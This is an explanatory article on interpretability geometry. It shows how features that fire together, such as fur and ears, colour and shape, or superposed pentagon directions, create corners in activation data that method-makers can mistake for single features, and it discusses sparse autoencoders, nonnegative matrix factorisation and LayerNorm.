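# Spurious extreme points: how features that fire together create false feature directions in activation data

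## What is an extreme point, and why look for features there?

A spurious extreme point is a corner in a neural network's activation data that several features create by firing together, and that an analyst can mistake for a single feature. The mistake matters in interpretability, the effort to explain a trained network from its internal numbers, because some methods look for features at the corners of the data.

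Suppose one layer of an image classifier marks fur with one number and ears with another. A photograph of a fur coat gives the pair (1, 0), a marble bust gives (0, 1), a bare wall gives (0, 0) and a cat gives (1, 1). Cats, dogs and rabbits are common in photographs, so fur and ears often appear together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses fur, ears and eyes as its example of a bundle of co-occurring features. On a plot, the four pairs are the corners of a square. A program that lists the corners and drops (0, 0) returns three directions: fur, ears, and a diagonal halfway between them. Someone who checks the images at the diagonal corner will find animals and will probably record "furry animal" as a third feature, although the layer has only two.

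### Activations as sums of features

The numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input form a vector, the activation $x$. The usual working assumption is that $x$ is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \qquad \|v_i\| = 1.$$

Each $v_i$ is the unit-length direction of one source feature, and the coefficient $a_i$ is how strongly that feature fires on this input. Most coefficients are zero on any given input, since a photograph of a cat usually contains no staircase, text or fire engine. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) allows at most $k$ features to be active at once. Elhage and colleagues instead use synthetic data in which each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues,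 2023) adds a vector to the sum that is the same for every input. The geometry below assumes this vector has been subtracted, so that the activation is zero when no feature fires.

It is uncertain how closely real networks follow the equation. Elhage and colleagues point to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", but they offer three working definitions of a feature and commit firmly to none. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that some meaningful features seem to have a more complicated shape than a single line. In the worked examples here, the equation is true by stipulation. Someone chooses the directions and coefficients, generates activations from them, and then checks what a method recovers.

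A layer with $n$ numbers can have at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and networks seem to have far more features than that. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write that there is ample evidence that networks linearly represent more concepts than they have neurons. This is called superposition. Because there are more feature directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular.

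Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with colours. Put red, green and blue in a plane, as three arrows of length one at 120° to each other:

$$v_R = (1, 0), \qquad v_G = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_B = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Three features now share two dimensions, so the activation alone is not always enough to tell two colours apart. A dark red with coefficients (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon pink with coefficients (1, 2/3, 2/3) lands there too, because its green and blue parts cancel each other vertically and together reduce the horizontal coordinate from 1 to 1/3. If at most two of the three primaries can be active, however, salmon is ruled out and every point of the plane has exactly one set of coefficients.

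*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the same triangle with a simple decoder that projects the activation onto each arrow and replaces negative results with zero. When one feature fires alone at strength $t$, the projections are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, so the decoder gets all three values exactly right. When all three fire at equal strength, they sum to zero, and the activation is the same as when nothing fires. The arrangement is usable because sparse features rarely fire together. Higher dimensions also provide far more room. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) notes that, for any fixed tolerance, the number of directions that are perpendicular to each other within that tolerance grows exponentially with $n$.

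### Corners and edges

If each data point is a pin in a board, a rubber band stretched around all the pins encloses their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. The hull includes its boundary and consists of all weighted averages of the points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The pins where the band bends are the extreme points, or vertices. *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2020) uses the standard definition, in which an extreme point of a convex set is a point of the set that does not lie between any two distinct points of the set. A pin in the middle of a straight stretch of band is on the boundary but is not an extreme point, because it lies between its neighbours.

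The hull depends on how long the vectors are. This is a problem because the same feature can fire weakly on one input and strongly on another, producing activations that differ in length but point the same way. The data cone ignores length. It is the set of all sums of data points with nonnegative weights, which need not add up to one. In the plane, if all the activations lie in the upper right quarter, the cone is a wedge with its tip at zero. The two edges of the wedge are its extreme rays, the directions in the cone that are not sums of other directions in it.

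A straight line across the wedge meets it in a segment, and the segment's endpoints, which are its extreme points, lie on the wedge's two extreme rays. In higher dimensions, the extreme rays of a cone with a proper tip likewise correspond to the extreme points of a slice across it. *Quadratic Convexification of a Square Truncated by a Hyperbola* (2026) gives the short argument for a cone of quadratic functions. If a ray splits into a sum of two others, then rescaling all three onto the slice gives a point that is a mixture of two others, and the converse also holds. By Minkowski's theorem, the slice is the convex hull of its extreme points, so the extreme rays are enough to rebuild the whole cone.

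### When the corners are the features

Looking for features at corners makes sense because it gives the right answer in the following case. Suppose no two source features fire on the same input, every feature fires on some input, and some inputs activate no features. For simplicity, suppose also that all features have the same maximum strength $A$. Then each activation is $a v_i$ for a single $i$, and the data lie on $m$ spokes that extend from zero.

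A point partway along a spoke is not a corner, because it lies between zero and the spoke's end. The end, $A v_i$, is a corner because it cannot be a mixture of other activations. Its inner product with $v_i$ is $A$, while every other activation has a smaller inner product with $v_i$, because it is shorter or points in a different direction. An average of numbers below $A$ cannot equal $A$. Apart from zero, the corners of the data are therefore the points $A v_1, \dots, A v_m$, one for each source feature. This argument holds in any number of dimensions, so it covers the three colours in the plane, whose hull is a triangle.

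The assumption of equal strengths matters here. Suppose fur and ears reach strength 1 along the two axes, and a third feature points along the diagonal but never exceeds 0.5. The third spoke ends at about (0.35, 0.35), inside the triangle that the other two make with zero, so the feature has no corner. This can't happen if the directions are linearly independent (none of them is a weighted sum of the others). Every source feature then has a corner whatever its greatest strength, and the extreme rays of the cone are also the source features. In practice, the assumption that fails most obviously is that features fire alone. When they overlap, sums such as (1, 1) can also become corners.

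*On Geometric Structure of Activation Spaces in Neural Networks* (2019) tested the activations of fully connected classifiers, one class and one layer at a time, and found that every vector was an extreme point of its class. The paper suggests that this is because the networks learn something different from every input. But the high dimension of the space could also explain the result, since random points in such a space are almost all extreme points unless there are exponentially many of them. With a little noise and a few hundred dimensions, a complete list of the extreme points of raw activations is roughly a list of the data. Useful methods therefore look for a limited number of directions that approximately account for the activations.

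### Learning the directions from data

If we knew the directions $v_i$, recovering the coefficients would be a well-understood problem. Levine recounts the classical result from compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) that a layer of width on the order of $s \log(m/s)$ is enough for exact recovery when the directions are suitably random and $s$ of the $m$ features are active. But we don't know the directions in a trained network, so Shi and colleagues separate finding the directions from recovering the coefficients. Success at reading a feature's value does not show that anyone has identified the right direction.

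Dictionary learning attempts both at once, using only the activations. It looks for a set of directions (the dictionary) and a sparse set of coefficients for each activation. Interpretability researchers mostly use the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of nonnegative numbers $z$ by applying a matrix, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The decoder multiplies $z$ by a matrix $W$ to rebuild the activation. Each column of $W$ is an atom, the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Researchers interpret the atoms as features. Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries, with between 512 and 131,072 latents, on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model.

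Training adjusts both parts to make the following loss small on average over the activations:

$$\|x - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1, \qquad z \ge 0, \qquad \|w_j\| = 1 \text{ for every atom } w_j.$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, $\lambda$ times the L1 norm of the code, which is the sum of the latent activations when $z$ is nonnegative. Later sections use the loss in this form. Some authors put a factor of ½ before the first term, which only rescales $\lambda$.

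The length of the atoms is constrained because training could otherwise make an atom ten times longer and its latent ten times smaller, which would cut that latent's penalty to a tenth without changing the reconstruction. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, rescales the atoms to length one after every training step.

The L1 penalty shrinks every active latent slightly, even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose one source feature fires at strength 2 and one atom points exactly along it. The loss is $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 2 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the latent is 1.9 instead of 2. Some later designs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and directly limiting the number of active latents, called L0. But setting L0 wrongly can distort the atoms. In a toy model with five source features, of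 which two are active on average, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) set L0 to 1.8. The atoms for four of the features picked up a component of the fifth when those features were positively correlated with it, but not when the correlation was zero.

The loss also depends on how $z$ is computed. In exact sparse coding, each activation gets the best possible $z$ for the current dictionary. In an SAE, the encoder computes $z$ in a single pass, and the result can be worse. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker procedure partly because it scales to very large datasets and partly because a stronger one might find features that the network itself cannot access. A theorem about the best dictionary under exact sparse coding therefore may not describe the dictionary that a trained SAE learns.

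Corners matter because $z$ cannot be negative, so the reconstructions $Wz$ fill a cone whose extreme rays are all atoms. To reconstruct the activations closely, the dictionary must have atoms at or beyond the edges of the data cone.

The loss has no term for source features, though. Classical theorems guarantee that dictionary learning finds the true directions, up to relabelling and rescaling, when the coefficients are sparse and the active features appear in well-spread combinations. Levine objects that the features of real networks co-occur and so violate the second condition. In the extreme case, if fur and ears always fired together in the same proportion, the activations would be exactly those of a layer with one feature along the diagonal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that when two features always co-occur, no reconstruction objective can reliably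 separate them without further assumptions.

### What "spurious" means

A composed direction is the direction of a sum of two or more source features. A spurious extreme point is an extreme point or extreme ray of the data that is not the direction of a single source feature. In the cat example, (1, 1) is a spurious extreme point, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) are not.

Learned atoms never match anything exactly, so a test needs tolerances. Plascencia counts an atom $u$ as a merger of features $i$ and $k$ if it lies within 0.05 of some combination $\alpha v_i + \beta v_k$, with both weights at least 0.1, and its cosine similarity to each feature is at most 0.9. The unit vector along the fur-and-ears diagonal easily meets these criteria, with weights and cosines of about 0.71. Levine lists as an open problem the general question of when the best dictionary recovers the true directions and when it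 merges co-occurring ones.

Both definitions presuppose a list of source features. The experimenter writes this list for synthetic data, but nobody has one for a trained network. Whether a sum of features in a trained network is spurious is disputed, because the network may itself treat the sum as a unit. Elhage and colleagues observed something similar in their toy models. When the network had room for only one of two correlated features $a$ and $b$, it stored $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and discarded the difference between them. No method could then recover the separate directions from the activations.

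## When does the sum of two features become an extreme point?

Suppose a layer has two source features with perpendicular directions $v_1$ and $v_2$, and each can fire at any strength from 0 to 1. If they never fire on the same input, the hull is the triangle with corners 0, $v_1$ and $v_2$. The equal mixture $\tfrac12 v_1 + \tfrac12 v_2$ is the midpoint of the triangle's longest side, so it is not a corner. A single input that activates both features can change the hull's shape.

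Every point of the triangle has coefficients that add up to at most 1. If both features fire at strength 0.4, the sum is 0.8 and the activation stays inside. If both fire at 0.6, the sum is 1.2, so the activation lies outside the triangle and becomes a fourth corner. If both fire at full strength, the hull is a square with corners 0, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_1 + v_2$. The new corner is the farthest from zero, at a distance of $\sqrt2$. It cannot be a mixture of other activations, because its coefficients add up to 2 and those of every other activation add up to less. This remains true even when the features also fire together at lower strengths and their activations fill the whole square.

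The sum is an extreme point as long as the feature directions are linearly independent, even if they are not perpendicular. Tilting $v_2$ towards $v_1$ turns the square into a parallelogram, which still has four corners. If there are more features than dimensions, some sums can fall inside the hull.

Sums can outnumber features when many features fire together. Fukuda and Weibel (2005) note in *On f-vectors of Minkowski additions of convex polytopes* that adding $d$ perpendicular segments gives a $d$-dimensional cube, which has $2^d$ corners but only $2d$ flat sides. Ten features that fire in every combination produce 1,024 corners, of which one is zero, ten are features and 1,013 are sums. The cube has only 20 sides, because each feature contributes one where it is off and one where it is at full strength. Sparsity reduces the number of sums, but they can still far outnumber the features.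 If at most two of 1,000 linearly independent features fire at once, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and each pair that fires at full strength adds a corner.

### Corners of the hull and edges of the cone

The sum of two features becomes extreme less easily in the data cone than in the hull. If each feature also fires alone, the cone contains both $v_1$ and $v_2$. Then $v_1 + v_2$ cannot be an extreme ray, because an extreme ray is not the sum of two other directions in the cone. The cone is a quarter of the plane with the two features as its edges, however often they fire together.

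Researchers in nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF), which explains data as nonnegative sums of parts, rely on this. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, call the condition separability, meaning that for every source, some data point contains only that source. In satellite images, such a point is a "pure pixel" that shows a single material, such as water or bare soil. When every source has such a point, the cone of the data equals the cone of the source directions.

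The sum can become an extreme ray when a feature never fires alone. Suppose $v_1$ fires alone or together with $v_2$ at equal strength, but $v_2$ fires only with $v_1$, as a child feature does with its parent. The cone then shrinks to a 45° wedge with edges $v_1$ and $v_1 + v_2$, and $v_2$ lies outside it. If three features fire only in pairs, at equal strength, the activations point along $v_1 + v_2$, $v_1 + v_3$ and $v_2 + v_3$. These directions are linearly independent, so all three are extreme rays, and none of the individual features is one.

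Equal strength is a strong assumption, though. Suppose two features always fire together, but each strength varies independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An input with strengths 0.9 and 0.01 points less than one degree away from $v_1$. Among $N$ inputs, the smallest ratio of the second strength to the first is about $2/N$ on average, so with 1,000 inputs one edge of the cone is typically about a tenth of a degree from $v_1$. The other edge is just as close to $v_2$, so the cone's edges nearly match both feature directions even though neither feature ever fires alone. But the hull still has a corner at or near $v_1 + v_2$.

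The recovery depends on the features' strengths sometimes coming close to zero. If both features always fire with strengths between 0.5 and 1, the ratio of their strengths stays between ½ and 2, and each edge of the cone is about 27° from the nearest feature. Features with a firing threshold might well behave this way.

Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, reproduce an example from earlier work by Laurberg and colleagues that shows how much can go wrong. In terms of source features, three features fire only in pairs, and one member of the pair is always twice as strong as the other. This gives six kinds of activation, such as $2v_1 + v_2$ and $v_1 + 2v_2$, and all six are extreme rays. If the $v_i$ are perpendicular, there is a second set of perpendicular unit directions that fits equally well:

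$$q_1 = \tfrac13(-v_1 + 2v_2 + 2v_3), \quad q_2 = \tfrac13(2v_1 - v_2 + 2v_3), \quad q_3 = \tfrac13(2v_1 + 2v_2 - v_3).$$

The activation $2v_1 + v_2$, for example, equals $q_2 + 2q_3$. The features in the new description also fire in pairs at a ratio of two to one, so sparsity doesn't favor either set. At ratios above two to one, the six rays are far enough apart to meet a condition that Fu and colleagues call "sufficiently scattered". This condition is weaker than separability because it doesn't require any data point to lie on a feature's own direction.

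### What normalisation does to the corner

An analyst might hope to get rid of the extra corner by removing the differences in length. Whether this works depends on how the activations are rescaled. Dividing $v_1 + v_2$ by the sum of its coefficients, or by its length, gives

$$\frac{v_1 + v_2}{1 + 1} = \tfrac12 v_1 + \tfrac12 v_2, \qquad \frac{v_1 + v_2}{\|v_1 + v_2\|} = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.71\,v_1 + 0.71\,v_2.$$

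The first result is the midpoint of the segment between $v_1$ and $v_2$. Dividing by the coefficient sum puts every activation on this segment, whose only corners are its two ends. This division takes a flat slice across the cone, so the corners of the normalised data correspond to the extreme rays of the original data.

The coefficients aren't known in advance. As a substitute, Fu and colleagues describe dividing each data point by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This works if there is no noise and the source directions have no negative entries, but feature directions in a network usually have some. Take $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$, whose sum is $(0.4, 0.8)$. After the division, the three points are $(1, 0)$, $(-0.43, 0.57)$ and $(0.33, 0.67)$. Where the first entry is 0.33, the segment between the first two points has a second entry of only 0.27, compared with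 0.67 for the third point, so the sum is again an extreme point. Dividing by a linear function that is positive on every activation avoids the problem. In this example, the first entry plus twice the second equals 1 for both features and 2 for their sum, so dividing by it moves the sum back to the midpoint.

Scaling to unit length has the opposite effect. It puts the activations on a sphere, where every point is an extreme point of the ball inside, since the midpoint of any two different points on the surface lies below the surface. The sum $v_1 + v_2$ is therefore still an extreme point, but so is every other mixture. Strengths of 1 and 0.3 give a different extreme point from strengths of 1 and 0.31, so there are as many extreme points as distinct directions in the data.

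This matters because transformers, the networks behind most language models, perform nearly this operation many times. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of an activation's $d$ entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) shows that the subtraction projects the activation onto the hyperplane perpendicular to $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and that the division gives it length $\sqrt d$. The paper studies how this affects attention, the step in which a transformer selects earlier positions by scoring vectors called keys against a query. A key inside the hull of the other keys can never get the highest score. In a small language model with eight-dimensional activations, between 32% and 51% of the keys in each layer were inside the hull without the scaling step, and none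 were with it.

Two details of LayerNorm make the sphere inexact. Trained models multiply each entry by a learned gain and add a learned bias, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid and moves it away from zero. Even before this step, a small constant in the denominator keeps the points slightly inside the sphere, as *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) explains. With the usual constant of $10^{-5}$ and entries of variance 1, the vectors are about five parts in a million too short. RMSNorm, a newer variant, doesn't subtract the mean but also scales vectors to a fixed length before applying the gain. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes RMSNorm as the de facto standard.

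A list of extreme points of normalised activations is therefore nearly useless as a list of features. Normalising makes less difference in practice than this suggests, because most raw activations in a few hundred dimensions are already extreme points. Brody and colleagues likewise expect the scaling to matter less in large models. An analyst who first subtracts the bias can still use the cone, because it ignores length and so has the same extreme rays before and after the scaling. The analyst can also read the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. According to Riechers, the standard design applies LayerNorm to copies that enter the attention and feed-forward blocks, and to the stream itself only just before the final output.

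### One colour and one shape

When two features are independent, each sometimes fires alone, which keeps their sum from being an extreme ray of the cone. But some features cannot fire alone, because they belong to groups and exactly one member of each group is always present. Suppose that every image shows one object, which is red, green or blue and is a square, a circle or a triangle. Each colour has a direction $c_i$ and each shape has a direction $s_j$. All six directions are linearly independent, and each present feature fires at strength 1. The activations are then the nine sums $c_i + s_j$.

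All nine activations are corners. In the red square's activation, for example, the coefficients of red and square add up to 2. In the other eight they add up to 1 or 0, so no mixture of those eight can equal the red square. All nine are also extreme rays, because each activation's coefficients add up to 2, which puts the nine points on one flat slice across the cone.

None of the six features lies in the cone, so none is an extreme ray. In any nonnegative combination of the nine activations, the colour coefficients and the shape coefficients have the same total. Pure red has a colour total of 1 and a shape total of 0, so it cannot be such a combination. This is a problem for any method that looks for features among mixtures of the data. For instance, *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes sparse autoencoders more stable across training runs by requiring each atom to lie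 in the convex hull of the activations. On the colour-and-shape data, the strict version of this method could not return any of the six features. The relaxed version allows small departures from the hull, but the features are not close to it.

There is also a deeper problem, which no amount of data removes. Choose any vector $u$, add it to all three colours and subtract it from all three shapes:

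$$c_i + s_j = (c_i + u) + (s_j - u).$$

Every activation stays the same. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) proves that the vectors in such a decomposition are "never uniquely determined" and concludes that an individual vector carries no meaning by itself. It also shows that the activations span at most $1 + \sum_i (n_i - 1)$ dimensions when group $i$ has $n_i$ members. For three colours and three shapes, this is $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$, one fewer than the six features.

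The data do determine the differences within a group. The red square minus the blue square equals the red circle minus the blue circle, and both equal $c_{\text{red}} - c_{\text{blue}}$. Trager and colleagues therefore write each activation as an overall mean plus a colour vector and a shape vector, and require the vectors in each group to add up to zero, which makes the decomposition unique. But its red vector is the original red vector minus the average of the three colour vectors, so adding yellow objects to the dataset changes it. If the original colour directions are perpendicular, the three centred colour vectors lie in a plane at 120° to one another, like the three colour arrows in the superposition example.

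The example resembles embeddings from CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. Trager and colleagues used CLIP to embed phrases that combine an attribute with an object, such as a colour with "bike" or "house", and found that the sum of an attribute vector and an object vector often approximated the phrase's embedding well.

Requiring every entry to be nonnegative can prevent the shift. Pan and Doshi-Velez analyse the same nine combinations as black-and-white patterns in which each colour and each shape has its own pixel. By a theorem of Donoho and Stodden, these patterns have only one nonnegative factorisation into six parts, because any shift would make some entry negative. The factorisation is no longer unique if we add one pixel that is always on. A fraction $t$ of that pixel can belong to every shape and the remaining $1 - t$ to every colour, and every $t$ between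 0 and 1 reproduces the data exactly. Feature directions in a network may have negative entries, so $u$ can be any vector.

The theorem also requires at least three members in each group. With two colours and two shapes there are four features and four sums, so a dictionary of the sums is the same size as a dictionary of the features and reproduces the data just as well.

The Swimmer dataset, a standard NMF benchmark, has this structure. It consists of 256 images of a torso with four limbs, each in one of four positions, which makes 16 parts. The formula of Trager and colleagues gives $1 + 4 \times 3 = 13$ dimensions, and *Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using Linear Optimization* (2013) reports that the matrix of parts has rank 13. The torso appears in every image, so it can belong to any of the limbs. In *Automatic Relevance Determination in Nonnegative Matrix Factorization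 with the β-Divergence* (2011), one algorithm returned limbs that each included an equal share of the torso.

### Minkowski sums

The square and the hull of the colour-and-shape data are both Minkowski sums. The Minkowski sum $A \oplus B$ of two sets is the set of all points $a + b$ with $a$ in $A$ and $b$ in $B$. The square is the sum of the segment from 0 to $v_1$ and the segment from 0 to $v_2$. The hull of the colour-and-shape data is the sum of a triangle of colours and a triangle of shapes.

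Every vertex of a Minkowski sum is a sum of vertices, one from each set. A vertex is the point that lies farthest in some direction $w$. Since $w \cdot (a + b) = w \cdot a + w \cdot b$, the farthest point of $A + B$ in that direction is the farthest point of $A$ plus the farthest point of $B$. A feature is therefore a vertex by itself only if zero is a vertex of every other set.

This explains why the two examples behave differently. Each segment of the square has a vertex at zero, which stands for a feature that is off. The colour triangle has no such vertex because some colour is always present. If objects could lack a colour, a shape or both, each group would gain a vertex at zero, giving $4 \times 4 = 16$ corners: zero, the six features and the nine sums. The extreme rays would then be exactly the six features.

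The converse of the rule fails, since a sum of vertices need not be a vertex. For example, two features with the same direction can each give a segment from 0 to $v$. The sum of these segments runs from 0 to $2v$, so $v$, the sum of the vertices $v$ and 0, is its midpoint and not a vertex. *Minkowski Sum of Polytopes Defined by Their Vertices* (2014) shows that the sum of two vertices is a vertex exactly when no other pair of points, one from each set, has the same sum. The sum therefore has at most as many vertices as the product of the two sets' vertex counts. Fukuda and Weibel prove that this limit can be reached even in low-dimensional spaces. In three dimensions, two suitably placed polygons with ten corners each have a sum with 100 corners.

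Real networks may produce activations of this form. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis for vision transformers, which split an image into small patches and compute an activation, or token, for each. Under this hypothesis, a layer's activations form a Minkowski sum of several polytopes, whose vertices are called archetypes. The token for a patch showing a rabbit might be the sum of a mixture of animal archetypes, a mixture of position archetypes and a mixture of depth archetypes. Only a few of the polytopes are supposed to contribute to any one token, which fits the definition of a Minkowski sum only if the others contain zero.

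The argument for the hypothesis starts with how attention works. An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors called values, with nonnegative weights that add up to one, so its output lies in their convex hull. The layer applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results, so the total lies in a Minkowski sum with one polytope per head. This part is a theorem, but the hypothesis is broader. The network computes new values for each image, so the polytopes can differ from image to image, and later steps, including normalisation, change the shape again.

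The evidence comes from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and is mixed. Fel and colleagues found that about ten archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens at least as well as a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 atoms. This suggests that the tokens of one image lie near a small polytope, but it does not show that the polytope is a sum, and the archetypes had the advantage of being fitted to that image. Fel and colleagues also report that the archetypes activate in groups, as the hypothesis predicts. Their remaining result fits the hypothesis less well. Straight lines between tokens quickly leave the region where tokens occur, while paths through neighbouring tokens stay close to it. A Minkowski sum of convex polytopes is itself convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The tokens would therefore have to occupy only part of the sum, such as some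 of its faces. Fel and colleagues present the proposal as a working hypothesis and accept that other geometries could produce similar patterns.

If the hypothesis is right, the corners of the activations are sums of archetypes, and a list of corners does not determine the archetypes. Fel and colleagues give the example of a rectangle, where one side can be a single segment or the sum of two shorter ones. Both descriptions give the same directions, so this ambiguity is mild. It is more serious for a regular hexagon, which is the sum of three segments, as if three features varied independently, and also the sum of two triangles, as if each of two groups always had one active member. The hexagon alone is not enough to determine which description is right. Some shapes can be decomposed in fewer ways. For example, a triangle is a Minkowski sum only of smaller copies of itself, apart from shifts.

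### How often is often enough?

The arguments about hulls and cones depend only on the support, the set of combinations that occur at all, and not on how probable each combination is. Fur and ears form the same square whether they appear together in 40% of photographs or one in a billion. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) builds a learning method on this distinction. It calls a support factorised if every value of one factor can occur with every value of the others, and notes that strongly correlated factors can still have a factorised support.

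Two features therefore don't need to be correlated to create the corner. Statistically independent features that each fire on 1% of inputs fire together on one input in 10,000, which is enough. Even negatively correlated features produce a square if they fire together once at full strength. The sum fails to be a corner only if the features never fire together or their joint firings are too weak to leave the triangle.

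Whether the corner appears in a sample depends on how often the two features fire together and how strongly. If they fire together with probability $p$, a sample of $N$ independent inputs contains at least one joint firing with probability $1 - (1 - p)^N$. For a pair that fires together once in a million inputs, this is about 0.1% with 1,000 inputs and 63% with a million. In a dataset as large as the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used, the pair would fire together about 8,000 times. If both strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, only one joint firing in 100 has both above 0.9, so a small sample may have a blunted corner some distance from $v_1 + v_2$.

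How often two features fire together also affects whether a method represents their sum. A combination that occurs once in a million inputs contributes almost nothing to a sparse autoencoder's average loss, however far it sticks out of the hull. The autoencoder needs enough examples of the combination for a joint atom to reduce that loss noticeably. A vertex finder that inspects every point can return the same combination even if it occurs only once.

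The solo firings that keep a sum from being an extreme ray can also be too rare to detect. Suppose ears appear without fur in one out of every 1,000 images that contain ears. In the full data, these images make ears an extreme ray of the cone. But a sample of 100 images with ears has about a 10% chance of including one, and a method that discards rare points as noise will remove it even if the sample includes it.

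## What happens when there are more features than dimensions?

If the feature directions are linearly independent, a feature that sometimes fires at full strength by itself is a corner of the convex hull of the activations, regardless of which other features fire. In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so the directions can't be linearly independent, and a feature can lie inside the hull, among sums of features that fire together.

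### Five features in a plane

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then rebuild them. When the features were equally important and each fired on 5% of inputs, the network arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Scaled to length one, the directions are

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = (0.309, 0.951), \quad v_3 = (-0.809, 0.588),$$
$$v_4 = (-0.809, -0.588), \quad v_5 = (0.309, -0.951).$$

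Elhage and colleagues describe this arrangement but do not examine its hull. The calculations below need only the coordinates.

If the features always fire alone, with strengths up to 1, the hull is the pentagon, and zero is in the middle. Now let $v_1$ and $v_2$ also fire together at full strength. Their sum is $(1.309, 0.951)$, which has length $2\cos 36° = 1.618$. The pentagon's edge between them is 0.809 from the centre, so the sum lies outside the pentagon and is a new corner. $v_1$ and $v_2$ are still corners too. For example, the line from $v_5$ to the new corner crosses the horizontal axis at 0.809, and $v_1$ is farther out, at 1. The hull now has six corners, of which five are features and one is a sum.

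Next, let $v_2$ and $v_3$ fire together as well. The midpoint of the two sums is

$$\tfrac12(v_1 + v_2) + \tfrac12(v_2 + v_3) = v_2 + \tfrac12(v_1 + v_3) = 1.309\,v_2.$$

This point is in the hull, and $v_2$ lies between it and zero. So $v_2$ is no longer a corner, even though its feature still fires alone at full strength on some inputs. The hull again has six corners, but only four of them are feature directions.

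If each of the five neighbouring pairs fires together, the five sums form a larger pentagon whose edges are $1.618 \times \cos 36° = 1.309$ from the centre. All five features lie inside it, and every corner is a sum. An analyst who lists the corners gets the right number of directions, evenly spaced, but each is 36° away from the nearest feature.

Weaker joint firing has less effect on the corners. If the two members of each pair always fire together at the same strength $t$, their sums become corners when $t$ exceeds 0.5, and the features stop being corners when $t$ exceeds about 0.76. Between these values the hull has ten corners, five features and five sums.

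The data cone can't identify the features here. Nonnegative combinations of the five directions reach every point of the plane, so the cone is the whole plane and has no extreme rays. This is true even if every feature fires alone, which would be enough to identify linearly independent features. In higher dimensions, the cone also fills the whole space if every direction has a positive inner product with at least one feature that fires alone. Activations taken straight after a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are an exception. They have no negative entries, so their cone has a proper tip.

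Two features that are not neighbours in the pentagon do not create a new corner when they fire together. For example, $v_1 + v_3$ equals $0.618\,v_2$, so it lies inside the pentagon, in the direction of a feature that isn't active. It does not become a corner even if all five features can fire in every combination. The hull is then a Minkowski sum of five segments, and each corner is the single farthest point in some direction $w$. For $v_1 + v_3$, $w$ would need positive inner products with $v_1$ and $v_3$ and a negative one with $v_2$, which is impossible because $v_2$ is a positive multiple of $v_1 + v_3$.

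Each corner that does exist is the sum of all the features with a positive projection onto some direction $w$. Bern and Eppstein prove this for sums of segments in *Optimization Over Zonotopes and Training Support Vector Machines*. In the pentagon, these are always two or three consecutive features. Three consecutive features also add up to a vector of length 1.618, since $v_5 + v_1 + v_2 = 1.618\,v_1$, so the hull is a regular decagon. Five of its corners point along true features, although three features are active at each of them.

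### Partners that cancel

Opposite directions can hide a feature more simply. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, imagine a network that stores five concepts in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. Suppose that an input can contain one hand sign, one side of a coin, or one of each. Since $v_{\text{tails}} = -v_{\text{heads}}$,

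$$v_{\text{rock}} = \tfrac12(v_{\text{rock}} + v_{\text{heads}}) + \tfrac12(v_{\text{rock}} + v_{\text{tails}}).$$

Rock is the midpoint of rock with heads and rock with tails, so it is not a corner, however often it appears alone. Heads isn't a corner either, because it is the average of heads with rock, heads with paper and heads with scissors. The hull is a triangular prism, and its six corners are the six combinations. Ivanov and colleagues use the example to argue that a list of separate features omits the relations between them, and they do not discuss corners. The same averaging applies to any feature whose partners average to zero.

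### Which features become neighbours?

In these examples, the hull depends on which features are close together and which fire together. In networks, these are not independent.

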